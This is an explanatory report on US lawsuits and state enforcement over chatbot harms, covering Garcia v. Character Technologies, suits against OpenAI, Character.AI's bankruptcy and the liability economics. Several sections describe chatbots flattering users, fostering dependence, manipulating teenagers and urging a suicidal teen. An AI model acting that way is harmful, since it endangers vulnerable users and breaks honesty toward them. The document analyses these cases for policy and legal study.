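A lawsuit can make a harmful design expensive for a company even if the company loses no customers. Families and injured users have filed dozens of suits against chatbot companies since 2024. How much these suits change the products depends on how often such claims succeed and how many of the people harmed sue.

### What a family has to prove

Most of these claims rest on state law, so the details vary, but a family usually has to establish five things:

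1. The company had a duty to take care. The law doesn't normally require anyone to prevent another person's suicide, but a company may have a duty if its own product created a foreseeable danger.
2. The chatbot is a product. Strict liability covers things like cars and water heaters. If a court decides that a chatbot is a service, the family can still sue for negligence, but then it has to show that the company was careless.
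3. The product had a design defect, or the company failed to warn of a danger. A missing age check might be a defect. Silence about a known risk of dependence might be a failure to warn.
4. The defect or the missing warning caused the harm.
5. The harm has a value in money. Damages cover losses such as medical bills and lost income, and sometimes include an extra sum, called punitive damages, to punish especially bad conduct.

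Two federal defences can defeat a claim that passes all these tests. One is Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, such as a defamatory post on a social network. The law applies less clearly to a chatbot, which writes its own replies, though a company can argue that those replies only rework what users and other people have written. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, but the best-known ruling, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, doesn't discuss Section 230.

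The First Amendment's protection of free speech is probably the greater threat to these suits. Courts have often used it to dismiss claims that a film or a game led someone to kill himself or another person. Calvert expects that if it covers what chatbots write, it will defeat most claims, including negligence claims, unless the family can meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

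### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Her lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project (2024), brought claims that included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment.

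Garcia alleges that Setzer began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. Within months he felt he couldn't go a day without a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The character asked him to stay faithful and to ignore other women's romantic interest. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version, spent more time alone and quit his basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked the character what it would say if he came home to it right now. The character urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

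The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which Judge Anne Conway signed on 20 May, takes these allegations as true and lets all but one type of claim proceed. The exception is intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the company had not directed its conduct at Garcia herself and she wasn't present when it happened.

Conway reasoned that Character.AI had a duty of care because it had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and was in a position to control that risk. She did not accept that the company had the sort of control over Setzer that a hospital has over a patient. For the failure-to-warn claim, it was enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger.

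Courts don't usually count ideas or words as products, so Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", such as what the characters wrote. Garcia could therefore use product liability to sue over the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

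It is unclear which side of this division sycophancy falls on. Training a model to agree with users is a design choice, as is giving a character a nervous stutter. But users encounter sycophancy only in the model's sentences, and a company can argue that a sentence like "your wife is wrong" is an opinion. If courts accept that argument, product liability will cover missing age checks but not most sycophancy.

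On free speech, Conway agreed that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she found that the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that they are. She drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in a 2024 Supreme Court case, about whether any human being has chosen what to express when a company leaves a decision to an AI.

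The free-speech group FIRE (2025) answers that developers make expressive decisions throughout the process of coding, training and fine-tuning a model to produce the output they want. This is a good argument where a company deliberately shaped the replies at issue. It could also help the plaintiffs, because a company that claims a chatbot's flattery as its own expression will find it harder to argue that the flattery was an accident of training.

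A defendant in federal court can't automatically appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) supported an immediate appeal on the speech question. The case settled without an appeals court deciding that question.

Conway also let Garcia continue her claims against Google, on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app and knowingly helped Character.AI. Google denied designing or managing the app. The law professor Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider evidence about what Google had done to fix the problems its employees raised in 2021.

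In January 2026 the parties, along with families in other states, agreed in principle to settle, and the court dismissed the case in October 2026. Calvert quotes a joint statement in which Garcia's lawyers and Character.AI praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety, but a statement negotiated as part of a settlement is poor evidence of it. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) lists similar suits in New York, Texas and Colorado.

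No court decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Setzer's death, whether its output was speech, or whether Google was responsible. Conway's ruling can persuade other judges but doesn't bind them.

### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they say that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. This allegation helps a design claim because it suggests that the company already had the means to build a safer version.

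Calvert reports that OpenAI disputes the cause of Raine's death and says ChatGPT refused many of his requests and directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines or people he trusted.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Relatives of four people who had died brought four, and three surviving users brought the rest. These suits are the most direct legal test of engagement-driven harm so far. In their petition, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs blame features that they say OpenAI designed to foster dependence: a memory for intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, heightened sycophancy, a push towards longer conversations and round-the-clock availability.

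In February 2026 a judge grouped these seven cases with the Raines' and four others so that one court could manage them together. OpenAI supported the grouping, while Raine's father and one other plaintiff opposed it. Coordination spares judges from deciding the same question repeatedly, but it can delay the case of a family that sued early. The order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

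Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions (Fortune, 2025). The son's own estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to halt that case in favour of the state one, but he refused in April 2026. According to Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between suicide and harm to others. Evidence that a company knew about one of these risks therefore won't always help a family suing over the other.

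Families of people shot in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits against OpenAI in April 2026. They claim the company was negligent because it had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and didn't tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In another case, over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Failing to report a threat is not an engagement-driven harm, but the courts' rulings on the duty to warn could affect the other cases.

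By July 2026, OpenAI faced about two dozen suits over suicide and self-harm. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. Four more people or families sued in October, the same week as eight states. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected these private suits to join the cases grouped in San Francisco (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

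No chatbot injury case appears to have produced a verdict or appellate ruling by early December 2026, and the first ChatGPT trial appears to have no firm date. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. More than two years after Garcia sued, companies don't know what a jury would make them pay.

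### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Many things contribute to a suicide, and most of the people in these cases had other troubles. Setzer had two psychiatric diagnoses and had just lost his phone. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened delusions he already had. He has to show how much ChatGPT worsened an illness that can cause delusions on its own.

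Lawsuits over psychosis also raise the question of whether the chatbot use or the illness came first. Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026), in *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, expect companies to argue that talking obsessively to a chatbot was a symptom of the illness and not its cause. The paper compares this to the long debate over whether cannabis causes psychosis or people who are becoming psychotic use more cannabis. There is little research on how chatbots affect mental health over a lifetime, so expert witnesses will have to argue the point case by case.

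The standard of proof can leave a company paying nothing for deaths that it did cause. Suppose that 20 people in a large group of vulnerable users would kill themselves in a given year anyway, and that a chatbot raises the number to 30. It has caused a third of the deaths. But nobody can tell which ones, so for each family the odds are two to one that their relative would have died regardless. A jury that needs to find causation more likely than not, and has only these figures, should reject all 30 claims. If the chatbot raises the risk by a factor of *R*, the probability that it caused any one death is:

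(*R* − 1)/*R*

This exceeds one half only when *R* is greater than 2, meaning the chatbot must more than double the risk. If it raised the risk by less, the family needs evidence about their own relative.

Chat logs can provide that evidence, which earlier product cases lacked. A family that blamed a video game for a killing could show that the killer had played it, but usually not what he was thinking at the time or how the game responded. A chatbot's log records both sides of the conversation, often up to the last minutes. It can show that the user disclosed a plan and that the chatbot then encouraged him. The disclosure helps to prove that the danger was foreseeable.

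Logs can also show where an idea came from. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, say that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says Habib had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the court accepts this, OpenAI will have fewer other explanations to offer than it has in Raine's case. But teenagers often hide distress from their families, and a boy drawn to conversations about suffering may already have been unhappy.

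The defence can also use these records. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to outside help presumably comes from Raine's logs. Lawyers on each side will quote the passages that suit them, and a jury may have to weigh thousands of messages. An expert could give the user's messages to a more cautious model and compare the replies. Safer replies would be good evidence that a safer design was possible, but the logs cannot show whether the person would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently.

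### What a company should expect to pay

A company that had to pay for all the harm it causes would take proper care, but in practice it pays only if someone sues and wins. The payment it should expect is:

expected liability = harm × chance of a suit × chance of success × share of the loss awarded

Take a hypothetical harm worth $10 million. Suppose that the victim or family has a 5% chance of suing and a 30% chance of winning if they do, and that a court would award the full loss:

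$10 million × 0.05 × 0.30 × 1 = $150,000

Because the company expects to pay only 1.5% of the harm, it has reason to buy fewer precautions. In the earlier example of a small chatbot company, a better system for detecting suicidal users was worth up to $200,000 a year. That system is now worth at most $3,000 a year to the company, so it won't install one that costs $50,000, even though society would gain four times that.

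These probabilities are invented, and better evidence or more willing plaintiffs would raise them. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Change to the example | Chance of a suit | Chance of success | Award as a share of the loss | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 30% | 100% | $150,000 |
| Chat logs make cases easier to win | 5% | 60% | 100% | $300,000 |
| More families sue | 20% | 30% | 100% | $600,000 |
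| Both | 20% | 60% | 100% | $1.2 million |
| Both, with large punitive damages | 20% | 60% | 500% | $6 million |

Even the last row falls short of the $10 million harm. The figure might be higher for a child's suicide with an incriminating chat log, since the parents have strong reasons to sue and law firms now advertise for such clients. It would be far lower for a marriage slowly damaged by a chatbot's flattery, because the husband may never suspect the chatbot, and a lawyer would be unlikely to take the case if he did. Lawsuits therefore push companies to handle suicidal users better, but give them almost no reason to stop flattering other users.

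The sums are also small next to OpenAI's income. If 50 plaintiffs each claimed $10 million and had a 30% chance of winning it, OpenAI should expect to pay $150 million. Advertising alone would bring that in within three weeks at the $3 billion annual rate its finance chief gave after Cyber Monday. Character.AI, which CBS News reported in 2026 had filed for bankruptcy, would need more than two years of revenue at its August 2026 rate to pay the same sum.

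### Pressure beyond the damages

The main objection to this calculation is that it leaves out the costs of a lawsuit other than damages. Suppose each suit costs a company $5 million in legal fees, executives' time and lost business, whether or not it wins. At a 5% chance of a suit, that adds $250,000 to the expected cost, more than the damages add. The total is still only 4% of the harm, because the company also avoids these costs whenever nobody sues.

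Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, may worry companies more than the fees do. The plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases expect to go through terabytes of data and question many employees under oath. An email in which staff warned about a danger could help every later plaintiff. Some claims about OpenAI's internal decisions are already public. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that new suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, filed in September 2026, allege that public relations officials overruled safety staff who wanted to report the shooter. OpenAI disputes the allegation, and no court has tested it.

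Fear of discovery also gives a company a reason to settle before the documents come out. A settlement compensates the family but can leave other users, regulators and rival companies knowing no more than before. The company may pay one plaintiff more than the case is worth because losing in court would encourage hundreds of others. This makes the first few suits more powerful than the formula implies, but it also helps explain why Garcia's case left so many questions unanswered.

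Publicity can reach people who never read court filings. While her suit was pending, Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee about chatbots whose memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Frances and colleagues doubt that public shaming works on AI companies and hope verdicts will work instead, citing two jury verdicts against social media companies in March 2026. But OpenAI responded to publicity when it withdrew the April 2025 update that had made its chatbot flatter users, so public shaming seems to work at least when the fault is obvious and easy to fix.

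Punitive damages could in principle fully close the gap. If a company pays for only 1.5% of the harm it does, a court would have to award about 67 times the loss, or $667 million in the example, to make it pay in full on average. Courts are unlikely to award that much, because the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation, on top of the compensation itself, would raise the expected payment to $1.5 million, or 15% of the harm.

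Companies have nevertheless changed their products before any jury ruled against them. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chats in November 2025, while Garcia's case was pending. The ban was costly for an app popular with teenagers and went well beyond a warning label. The suits probably contributed, but by then the company also faced a Senate hearing, new legislation and an FTC inquiry, so it is hard to say how much the suits mattered.

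## The bankruptcy of Character.AI and defendants who cannot pay

A family that wins in court can collect only what the company has. A *judgment-proof defendant* has too little money or insurance to pay for the harm it caused, so it has less reason to prevent that harm. Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, is the first large chatbot company to pose this problem.

### Why a poor company takes less care

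In Shavell's theory of accident law, a company that must pay for all the harm it does will take a precaution costing *x* whenever *x* is less than (*p* − *p′*)*h*, the reduction in expected harm. But a company whose assets are worth only *A* can't lose more than *A*. If *A* is smaller than *h*, the condition becomes:

*x* < (*p* − *p′*)*A*

In the earlier example, a system for detecting suicidal users cut a small company's yearly risk of causing a death by two percentage points. The system was worth $200,000 a year to a company that would owe $10 million for a death and could pay it. If the company has only $2 million, the system is worth $40,000 a year, so the company won't install one that costs $100,000.

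Punitive damages don't help here, because a company with $2 million loses the same amount whether the jury awards $10 million or $100 million. Most victims also never sue or win, which lowers the company's expected losses further. If only 1.5% of deaths lead to payment, as in the earlier example, the system is worth only $600 a year to this company. Once the claims against a company exceed its assets, another death doesn't increase its owners' financial losses.

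OpenAI could afford to lose many lawsuits, so the problem mostly concerns smaller companies, which make many of the companion apps. These apps may also be more dangerous than general-purpose chatbots. In the study of adolescent emergencies that JCOTS cites, companion chatbots did far worse than general-purpose ones. Lawsuits may therefore have the least effect on the companies whose products most need to change.

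### Google's deal

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021 after leaving Google. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that by March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, though it had no revenue. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology and bring back the founders and dozens of their colleagues. Garcia sued about two months later.

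Most of that $2.7 billion can't have stayed in the company. Yang (2026), in *Character.AI破产启示录*, a Chinese article on the lessons of the bankruptcy, puts the company's running costs at up to $30 million a month. Even with no revenue, it would have spent about $780 million at that rate in the 26 months before it filed. The remaining $1.9 billion presumably went to shareholders, including the founders and early investors.

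A deal like this can leave a company unable to pay a court judgment. The people who built the product leave with the money they earned from it, and the company keeps the product and most of the legal risk. Nothing suggests that Google or the founders intended this, and Garcia's suit named them as well as the company.

The judgment-proof problem doesn't explain everything Character.AI did, however. Sewell Setzer used the app from April 2023 to February 2024, when investors still valued the company highly. It had plenty to lose from a lawsuit then, but no family had yet sued it over a death.

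### The ban on teenagers and the users who left

Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* that in 2025 Character.AI discussed selling itself or raising a few hundred million dollars at a valuation above $1 billion. It also began showing ads that year. From October 2025 it gradually restricted users under 18 until they could no longer have open-ended chats. The company called these steps "more conservative than our peers". In early 2026 it added in-app purchases, and it cut costs by adapting freely available models instead of building its own.

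Users complained about the restrictions, and the news site 404 Media described the changes to the app as "enshittification", which means making a service worse to get more money from it. But revenue kept rising. According to Rijo's account of the chief executive's declaration, monthly ad sales grew from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. Subscriptions also reached their highest level that August, partly because the company had spent more on marketing.

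The ban may have saved the company money. In 2026 the average user cost more in computing than they generated in revenue, so unless teenagers brought in much more than average, the company was better off each month without them. The ban is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a company will give up profit for safety, though the company did risk looking less popular to investors.

The app seems to have lost users. Yang's figures, probably from before the ban, are more than 20 million monthly users and 75 minutes a day per user, while the declaration gives 12 million users and 120 minutes. If both sets of figures are right, total use fell only from about 25 million hours a day to 24 million. That would mean mostly light users left and the people most at risk of dependence stayed.

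Only about a tenth of the app's US accounts belong to people who registered as minors, so teenagers can't account for most of the fall unless many of them had lied about their age. Nobody appears to have tracked where the teenagers went, but PolyBuzz and Talkie are two obvious alternatives. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, these apps responded manipulatively to goodbyes about twice as often as Character.AI did. The ban may have made things worse for teenagers who switched to one of them.

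### What brought the company down

*Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company telling the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash. Critics of Character.AI might like to think that the lawsuits destroyed it, which would suggest that liability works, but the company listed potential liabilities as only one of several causes. The article also relays 404 Media's figures from the declaration.

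The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, about half of what it spent on computing each month in 2025.

From January to August 2026, salaries and benefits cost $19.7 million. With computing included, costs were about $9.5 million a month. Even if the company had earned its best month's revenue every month and paid no legal fees, it would have lost more than $4 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company, in its own filings, describes the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

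But many AI companies lose money and survive because investors keep funding them. Character.AI was also getting closer to covering its costs, because its revenue had grown while its monthly spending on computing had roughly halved since 2024. A patient investor might have kept it running until it broke even. Rijo reports that, according to the declaration, lawsuits and regulators scared investors away, and Yang reports that none of 28 potential buyers would buy the whole company.

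Investors had other reasons not to invest. The founders had left, Google already had a licence to the technology, and many employees were quitting because they doubted the company would last. Managers of a failed company may also prefer to blame lawyers and regulators for its failure. The business probably would have needed rescuing even without the lawsuits, which probably made a rescue less likely.

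If that is right, lawsuits can cost a company much more than the damages, because they also frighten its investors. Other companion start-ups will have noticed. The threat is weaker for Google or Meta, which can pay for a chatbot out of advertising revenue.

### The sale of the app and its users' chats

Character.AI filed under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep running while a court supervises the sale of its assets. Disney opened the bidding at $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. It wanted the staff but not the app. It had already hired the chief executive, and it budgeted $180 million for other employees, according to *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* (Lang, 2026). More than 60 people would share this over three years, or about $1 million a year each, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed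 in *Character.AI绝大部分员工有望被迪士尼雇佣* (Yang, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered $10 million for the app and its users' data. Harrison Dupré reports that the company's owners set it up on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it as lead bidder. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on knowing who it was. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

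State attorneys general had been worried about such a sale from the start. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any buyer would have to meet nine conditions. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, lists some of them:

- effective age checks
- the removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers
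- no training of models on chats beyond what users had agreed to
- advertising opt-outs that apply to a user's whole account

Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract Character.AI offered buyers in November contained none of the nine conditions. The court could still add such terms when it approves a sale.

Later that month, 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale itself. They said it covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reports that people had told these chatbots about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The states also said the buyer would not have to delete a user's data on request. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data,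 AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports their argument that the company had promised never to sell the data. At the states' urging, the court appointed an independent ombudsman to review the sale's effect on users' privacy.

Character.AI replied that it was selling a working app and the chats had to go with it so people could keep their accounts and characters. This is a reasonable answer for people who still use the app, but it has only 12 million monthly users worldwide, so at least 9 million of the 21 million US accounts aren't used in a typical month. The owners of those accounts gain little from the transfer, and some may not know about it.

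Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won its licence for $20 million. The terms exclude the accounts of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The states probably deserve some credit for this, though the exclusion won't protect a 14-year-old who registered as an adult. Neither sale is final. The judge is due to consider both at a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026, and Immersive Holdings can buy the app if Smirks and Pangs drops out.

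### Who bore the cost

The early shareholders probably did well out of Google's deal. Anyone who still held shares in October 2026 will probably get little or nothing, because creditors are paid first and the money may not cover the debts. Only $24.7 million of the winning bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's $20 million brings the total to $44.7 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owes more than $50 million, and the costs of the bankruptcy will reduce the amount available to creditors.

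Families who settled in January 2026 may have received their money before the filing. Anyone with an unpaid claim will generally be paid after lenders whose loans are secured on the company's assets. At $10 million per death, five new claims would exceed the cash from the sale. A bankruptcy filing also automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company, but it generally doesn't stop states from enforcing their laws, as Kentucky and Pennsylvania are trying to do.

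Google is the obvious party that could pay. If courts hold a large company responsible for harm caused by a start-up whose technology it supplied, victims can collect damages, and the large company has a reason to check how safe the start-up's product is. Garcia's settlement left open whether courts would do so, and the public doesn't know how much Google contributed to the settlement, if anything.

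The more general solution is to require by law that every chatbot company carry enough liability insurance. Even a poor company's victims could then collect compensation, and insurers would have a reason to demand safeguards. But insurers are wary of these risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has written optional clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. Insurers can add them to ordinary business liability policies from January 2026. If a small company's policy includes such a clause, the company has to pay for these injuries from its own assets, and no insurer checks its product.

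The alternative is to enforce safety rules before anyone is hurt, since a company can follow a rule even if it could never pay damages for breaking it. Character.AI adopted its limits on minors voluntarily, not under such a rule. The states warn that a buyer could reverse those limits, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026).

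Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain the app's safety standards. But it is a new company with no other known business, so unless Octave Advisors gives it more money or buys insurance, a future victim could collect little beyond the value of the app. The users it inherits will cost more in computing than they bring in, so it will have a strong reason to show them more ads or sell them more extras.

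## Enforcement and new statutes in the United States

Each state's *attorney general*, its chief legal officer, can sue a chatbot company under the state's consumer protection law even if no victim sues. Between January and November 2026, at least 13 states sued Character.AI or OpenAI, mostly under laws that predate the companies' chatbots. Legislatures have also begun to write laws specifically for chatbots.

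### How a state's suit differs from a family's

A family suing over a relative's death has to show that the chatbot caused it, while a state suing for deception has to show only that the company misled consumers about something important, such as whether the product is safe for children. A state can also sue over an *unfair* practice, which usually means one that causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits.

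Proving that a practice is unfair requires evidence of harm, but figures for users as a group may be enough. In the earlier example, the chatbot caused ten of the 30 suicides, but nobody could tell which ten, so all 30 families would probably lose their lawsuits. A state could rely on the ten extra deaths without showing which ones they were.

A state can usually seek a penalty for each violation, however much harm it did. Kentucky's law allows up to $2,000 per wilful violation, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI. The total depends on what the court counts. The company has 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors, and about one American in 75 lives in Kentucky. If Kentucky has its share of those accounts and each one counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is:

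2,100,000 ÷ 75 × $2,000 = $56 million

That is more than the company's bankruptcy sale is due to raise. If the court instead counts ten misleading statements, the maximum is $20,000.

A family that wins a lawsuit against a chatbot company usually gets money, and the company may prefer to keep the design and pay the next family too. A court can also order the company to change its product. If the company ignores the order, it faces penalties that can grow until it obeys.

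States can also see a company's internal documents before they sue. Kentucky based part of its complaint on documents it had obtained from Character.AI. But it had agreed to keep them confidential and removed the passages that relied on them from the public version, so customers and investors learned little from the documents.

### The suits against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on 8 January 2026. It accuses them of promoting the app as safe for children while knowing about sexual and manipulative conversations, and of exploiting children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones. It also says the company's ban on open-ended chats for teenagers doesn't work, because a child can enter a false birthdate. Kentucky wants penalties, an order against further deception, and the profits the defendants made from the deception.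 Taking those profits would reduce the financial reward for keeping children engaged.

The complaint quotes a 2023 interview in which Shazeer explained why Google had not released a similar chatbot. He guessed that the reason was "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain", and thought a start-up could move faster. This fits Shavell's theory that a company with less to lose takes less care. Suing the founders personally could make future founders more careful, if the court finds them liable.

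Pennsylvania sued on 1 May under its ban on practising medicine without a licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) quotes a clause under which the state need not show an injury to any individual. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration said its investigators had found characters claiming to be psychiatrists, including one that gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. The state is seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The injunction would protect people who think they are talking to a doctor, but it wouldn't affect a character that presents itself as a friend and agrees with whatever the user believes.

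It is unclear how far either case has progressed. Character.AI is bankrupt, and the states would have to seek payment alongside other creditors, so an order to change the app may do more good than a penalty. Kentucky has asked for an order that would also bind the company's successors. Such an order may not bind Smirks and Pangs, which is trying to buy the app, because a bankruptcy sale can free a buyer from some of the seller's liabilities.

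### The suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state alleges product liability, negligence and deceptive practices. The state seeks civil penalties and an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) quotes the state's claim that minors have become addicted to "a tool that feigns human compassion".

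On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how well it tests ChatGPT for safety. They are demanding strong safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026).

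Texas followed in October with a suit against OpenAI that calls ChatGPT addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued in November over both OpenAI's claims about safety and the wider dangers of its models, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). None of the suits against OpenAI appears to have reached trial.

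If a court accepts that pretended compassion is deceptive, consumer law will apply to sycophancy itself. Deception may be hard to prove, because OpenAI can answer that users know ChatGPT is a program. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) notes that people usually know this and can become attached anyway.

The claim about safety testing looks stronger. OpenAI has admitted that none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy when it released the flattering update of April 2025. But a company can avoid making false safety claims by saying less about safety, without changing its chatbot. To make ChatGPT safer, the states will need orders about its design as well as its advertising.

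OpenAI replied that it already protects children and will keep improving ChatGPT. All the allegations may predate the version for teenagers that it introduced in August 2026, though the states doubt that this version is safer. According to company figures reported by Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. But a teenager who uses it for homework may also confide in it, and a small number may talk to it for hours despite the low average.

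OpenAI also said it wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is convenient for a defendant, since new laws take time to pass, but it is also reasonable. If a court makes only ChatGPT less engaging, some users will switch to a more engaging rival and may be no safer. Meta made a similar appeal to its competitors after settling with the states over social media in August.

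### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025, after its commissioners voted 3–0 for it, according to the agency. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists the companies as Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they approve characters, test for harm and make money from users' engagement, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb. Their answers could show whether a company knew that a profitable feature was harming people, which outside experiments can't establish.

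The inquiry is a study, however, not an enforcement case. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), warned at the start that reports from such studies often take years, and nearly 15 months later the FTC does not appear to have published any findings. In October 2026, the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about possible consumer protection violations, as part of an investigation it had begun that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

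In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on accuracy in AI. Under the proposal, a developer probably deceives users if it steers a chatbot towards goals they don't expect and doesn't tell them. This could cover training a chatbot to win approval at the expense of accuracy.

Techdirt's opinion piece *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that what the FTC calls steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects. One of its examples is Truthly, a Catholic chatbot that discloses its outlook but also promises the truth. The FTC might accuse Truthly of false advertising for giving the religious answers its users want.

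A company could comply with the policy by disclosing that it puts other goals ahead of accuracy. Such a disclosure would protect users less than it seems to. In the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, warning people about sycophancy did not measurably reduce its effect on their judgement.

### California's and New York's laws

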